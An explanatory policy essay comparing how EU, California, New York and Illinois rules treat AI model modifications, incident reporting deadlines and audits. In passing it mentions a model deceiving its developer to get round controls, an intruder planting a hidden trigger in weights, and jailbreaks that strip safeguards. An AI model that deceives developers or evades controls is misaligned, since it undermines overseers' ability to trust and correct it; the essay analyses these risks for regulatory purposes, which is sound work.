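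The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, by insiders as well as outsiders. It must also explain how the company decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, which developers publish when they release a new or "substantially modified" model. Each company therefore defines a substantial change for itself, but outsiders can read the definition. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

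SB 53 also requires reports of "critical safety incidents". Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. The other kinds are harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

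New York's legislature originally passed a broader rule. Its June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have required developers to report theft of weights, unauthorised access to them, and critical failures of the controls that limit who can modify a model. Developers would have had to report these incidents if they showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been harmed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it close to California's law, and she presented the result as a common benchmark for the two states. The amended act keeps a shorter reporting deadline than California's and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

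Developers had pressed for consistent rules. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they followed the EU's code of practice or had a testing agreement with the federal government. A single definition helps a company that has just discovered an intrusion, but New York achieved consistency by adopting the narrower definition.

### Reporting deadlines

For high-risk systems in the EU, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for them, including one for security breaches.

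| Rule | What triggers a report | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Most other serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU code of practice, models with systemic risk | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
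| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system may not alter it after a serious incident in a way that could affect later investigation of the causes until it has told the authorities. The provider can still switch the system off, but should not repair it without telling them first, because the repair could remove evidence that investigators need.

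### Five modifications under these laws

Suppose a company sells a general chatbot in the EU, California and New York. It trained the underlying model with more than 10²⁶ operations, has annual revenue above $500 million and has signed the EU code.

| Event | Who answers | What they must report | Must anyone repeat the audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee changes the system prompt | The company | Nothing, unless serious harm follows | No |
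| A user finds a jailbreak | The company for its safeguards, the user for misuse | Nothing, unless serious harm follows | No |
| An intruder changes the weights | The company | A serious breach to the AI Office within five days; to the two states only if it becomes a critical safety incident | No, but the company has to update its risk report to the AI Office if the old one no longer holds |
| A customer fine-tunes the model | The customer for its own product, but almost never as the model's provider | Usually nothing | No |
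| The company swaps the model after an audit | The company | An updated risk report to the AI Office if the risks have materially changed; a public report in California and New York if the change is substantial | No, but Illinois's annual audits start in 2028 |

Every entry in the last column is "No" because none of these laws yet requires a general chatbot to have an independent audit that a modification could invalidate. The code does expect outside evaluators to help assess most models with systemic risk, but allows exceptions. The answers differ considerably for high-risk systems.

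### The employee's prompt change

If someone changed Grok's prompt without approval today, the AI Office would be responsible for supervision, because the Omnibus gives it exclusive responsibility for AI systems built into very large online platforms such as X. But xAI would have no specific duty to report the altered prompt unless Grok's answers led to a serious incident.

The EU's GPAI Code of Practice may help establish who inside the company should have prevented the change. Signatories must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment and offers a checklist. xAI signed the code's safety chapter, so the AI Office could ask it who holds each role. However, the roles concern systemic risks, and a prompt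 that makes a chatbot talk about South Africa may not qualify as one.

The rules would be much stricter for a recruitment tool after December 2027. Suppose an employee of the vendor adds an instruction to rank older applicants lower. The change looks like a substantial modification, because the vendor did not plan it and age discrimination affects compliance. It may also breach fundamental rights law, in which case the vendor has 15 days to report it. If the employee instead works for the retailer that uses the tool, the retailer could become its provider.

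The Act doesn't say whether restoring the old prompt removes the need for a new assessment. Restoring it probably should, since the assessed configuration is back in use. The vendor would still have to find out which applicants the altered version had rejected.

### The user's jailbreak

California's SB 53, which was written for frontier models, was already in force when Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. On the public facts, the bypass was not a critical safety incident, because it injured nobody and did not involve the weights, so the law did not require a report. The federal government withdrew the model under export law.

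The EU has gone furthest on jailbreaks in its new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system for that purpose, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council say that providers must account for foreseeable attempts to circumvent those safeguards and must correct reported misuse. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

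Legislators did not want to stop companies from developing image generation, and they required providers to take only reasonable measures. A single successful jailbreak therefore does not prove a violation. A provider that ignored reports of the same jailbreak prompt for months would have a much weaker defence.

It is unclear whether removing a safeguard from an open model's weights is a "significant technical modification". The change is technical, but the Financial Times made it in minutes. If it counts as significant, the developer has little responsibility for what the altered model produces. If it doesn't, releasing an open image model without a very durable safeguard could be unlawful. The legislators say the measures they expect depend partly on how the developer releases the model, including as open source, but they do not resolve the question.

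### The intruder's change to the weights

Suppose an intruder plants a hidden trigger in a frontier model and the developer finds the trigger before anyone uses it. If the developer has signed the EU code, it would have to report a breach this serious. California and New York would not normally require a report, because nobody has died or been injured.

A narrow reporting trigger spares state officials from reading about every failed attack. But an intruder who has changed the weights has already done the hardest part, and might be targeting another developer too. New York's original wording would have handled this case better, since proof that an outsider can change a frontier model's weights is fairly good evidence of increased risk.

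For a high-risk system, the provider would normally restore the approved weights from a protected copy and check their hash. The provider needs a new assessment only if it cannot restore the approved version or decides to keep some of the changes.

### The downstream firm's fine-tuning

A bank that fine-tunes an open model to answer questions about opening hours has few duties under these laws. If it uses the same model to decide who gets a loan, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess it. The EU's rules for high-risk uses depend on the system's purpose, so they apply even if the bank's fine-tuning falls below the one-third threshold.

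Some cases fall between the two. CERRE describes a company that gives all its employees a general assistant, which the HR department then uses to summarise CVs and compare candidates. The company may now have a recruitment tool, even though nobody decided to build one. A low threshold for treating such companies as providers would include a huge number of ordinary employers, while a high threshold would let them rank applicants with a system that nobody has tested for that purpose.

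The computing threshold leaves its largest gap in general assistants. A company can remove most of a model's safeguards and offer the result as an ordinary chatbot without reaching the threshold or falling under the high-risk rules. SB 53 does not cover the company unless it used more than 10²⁶ operations itself. The ban on sexual images would still apply, as would ordinary criminal and consumer law, but the company would not have to test whether the altered model helps with weapons or cyberattacks.

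### The provider's swap after an audit

The one-third threshold applies only to downstream companies. When the original developer trains its model further, even after release, the Commission still treats the result as the same model, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025). A model from a separate large pretraining run does count as new. This rule spares developers a new set of paperwork for every update, but it also lets them change a model much more than any customer could before it legally becomes a different one.

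The code partly fills the gap by requiring signatories to update their risk report to the AI Office when a change materially undermines the report, and at least every six months for their most capable models. The developer judges whether a change is material, as it does under SB 53.

Whether a modified high-risk system needs a new assessment depends on what the original assessment covered. In one of CERRE's variations on the recruitment tool, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside it with a newer version, and the tool's predictions change significantly. The vendor may not need a new assessment if it planned for such replacements and tested their limits. Vendors therefore have an incentive to define the original assessment broadly, and regulators should check whether the tests covered every change the vendor claims to have planned for.

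The legal status of staged releases is also unclear. CERRE points out that trying a new version on some users could count either as research or as putting the modified system into use. In the second case, a high-risk system could need a new assessment before the trial.

None of these rules directly forbids giving an auditor a better model than the public gets. A company that gave the AI Office misleading information about doing so could be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, and California's SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so damage to the developer's reputation would probably matter more.

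### Compulsory audits and registered auditors

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A fixed schedule makes audits hard to avoid, but it is not tied to when the developer releases models. If a developer replaces its model every two months, an audit of the model in use each January covers one of the year's six versions. A better rule would also require a shorter check after any change that the previous audit listed as material.

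California has twice considered similar audits for frontier developers. SB 1047 would have required them from 2026 and treated a fine-tuned frontier model as a new model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. An early draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before Newsom signed the bill. The final law still applies only to the largest models, so it is open to the same objection he made to SB 1047.

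The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI systems. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer would have gained a defence against some injury claims if its system was certified when the injury happened.

This would have made a great deal of money depend on whether a modified system still counted as the certified one. A developer that changed its classifier the day after certification would want the certificate to cover the new version, and an injured person would argue that it did not. To settle such disputes, each certificate would need to list the conditions it depends on, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Competition between private certifiers could also reward the most lenient one, unless the Attorney General was willing to withdraw designations.

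AB 1405, also in its 2025 form, would create a state register of AI auditors. Auditors would have to enrol before doing any AI audit that state law requires, and the public could report misconduct by auditors. A register makes it harder for an auditor with a bad record to keep finding clients, but enrolling does not show that an auditor is competent. The register would also cover few audits at first, because SB 53 does not require any.
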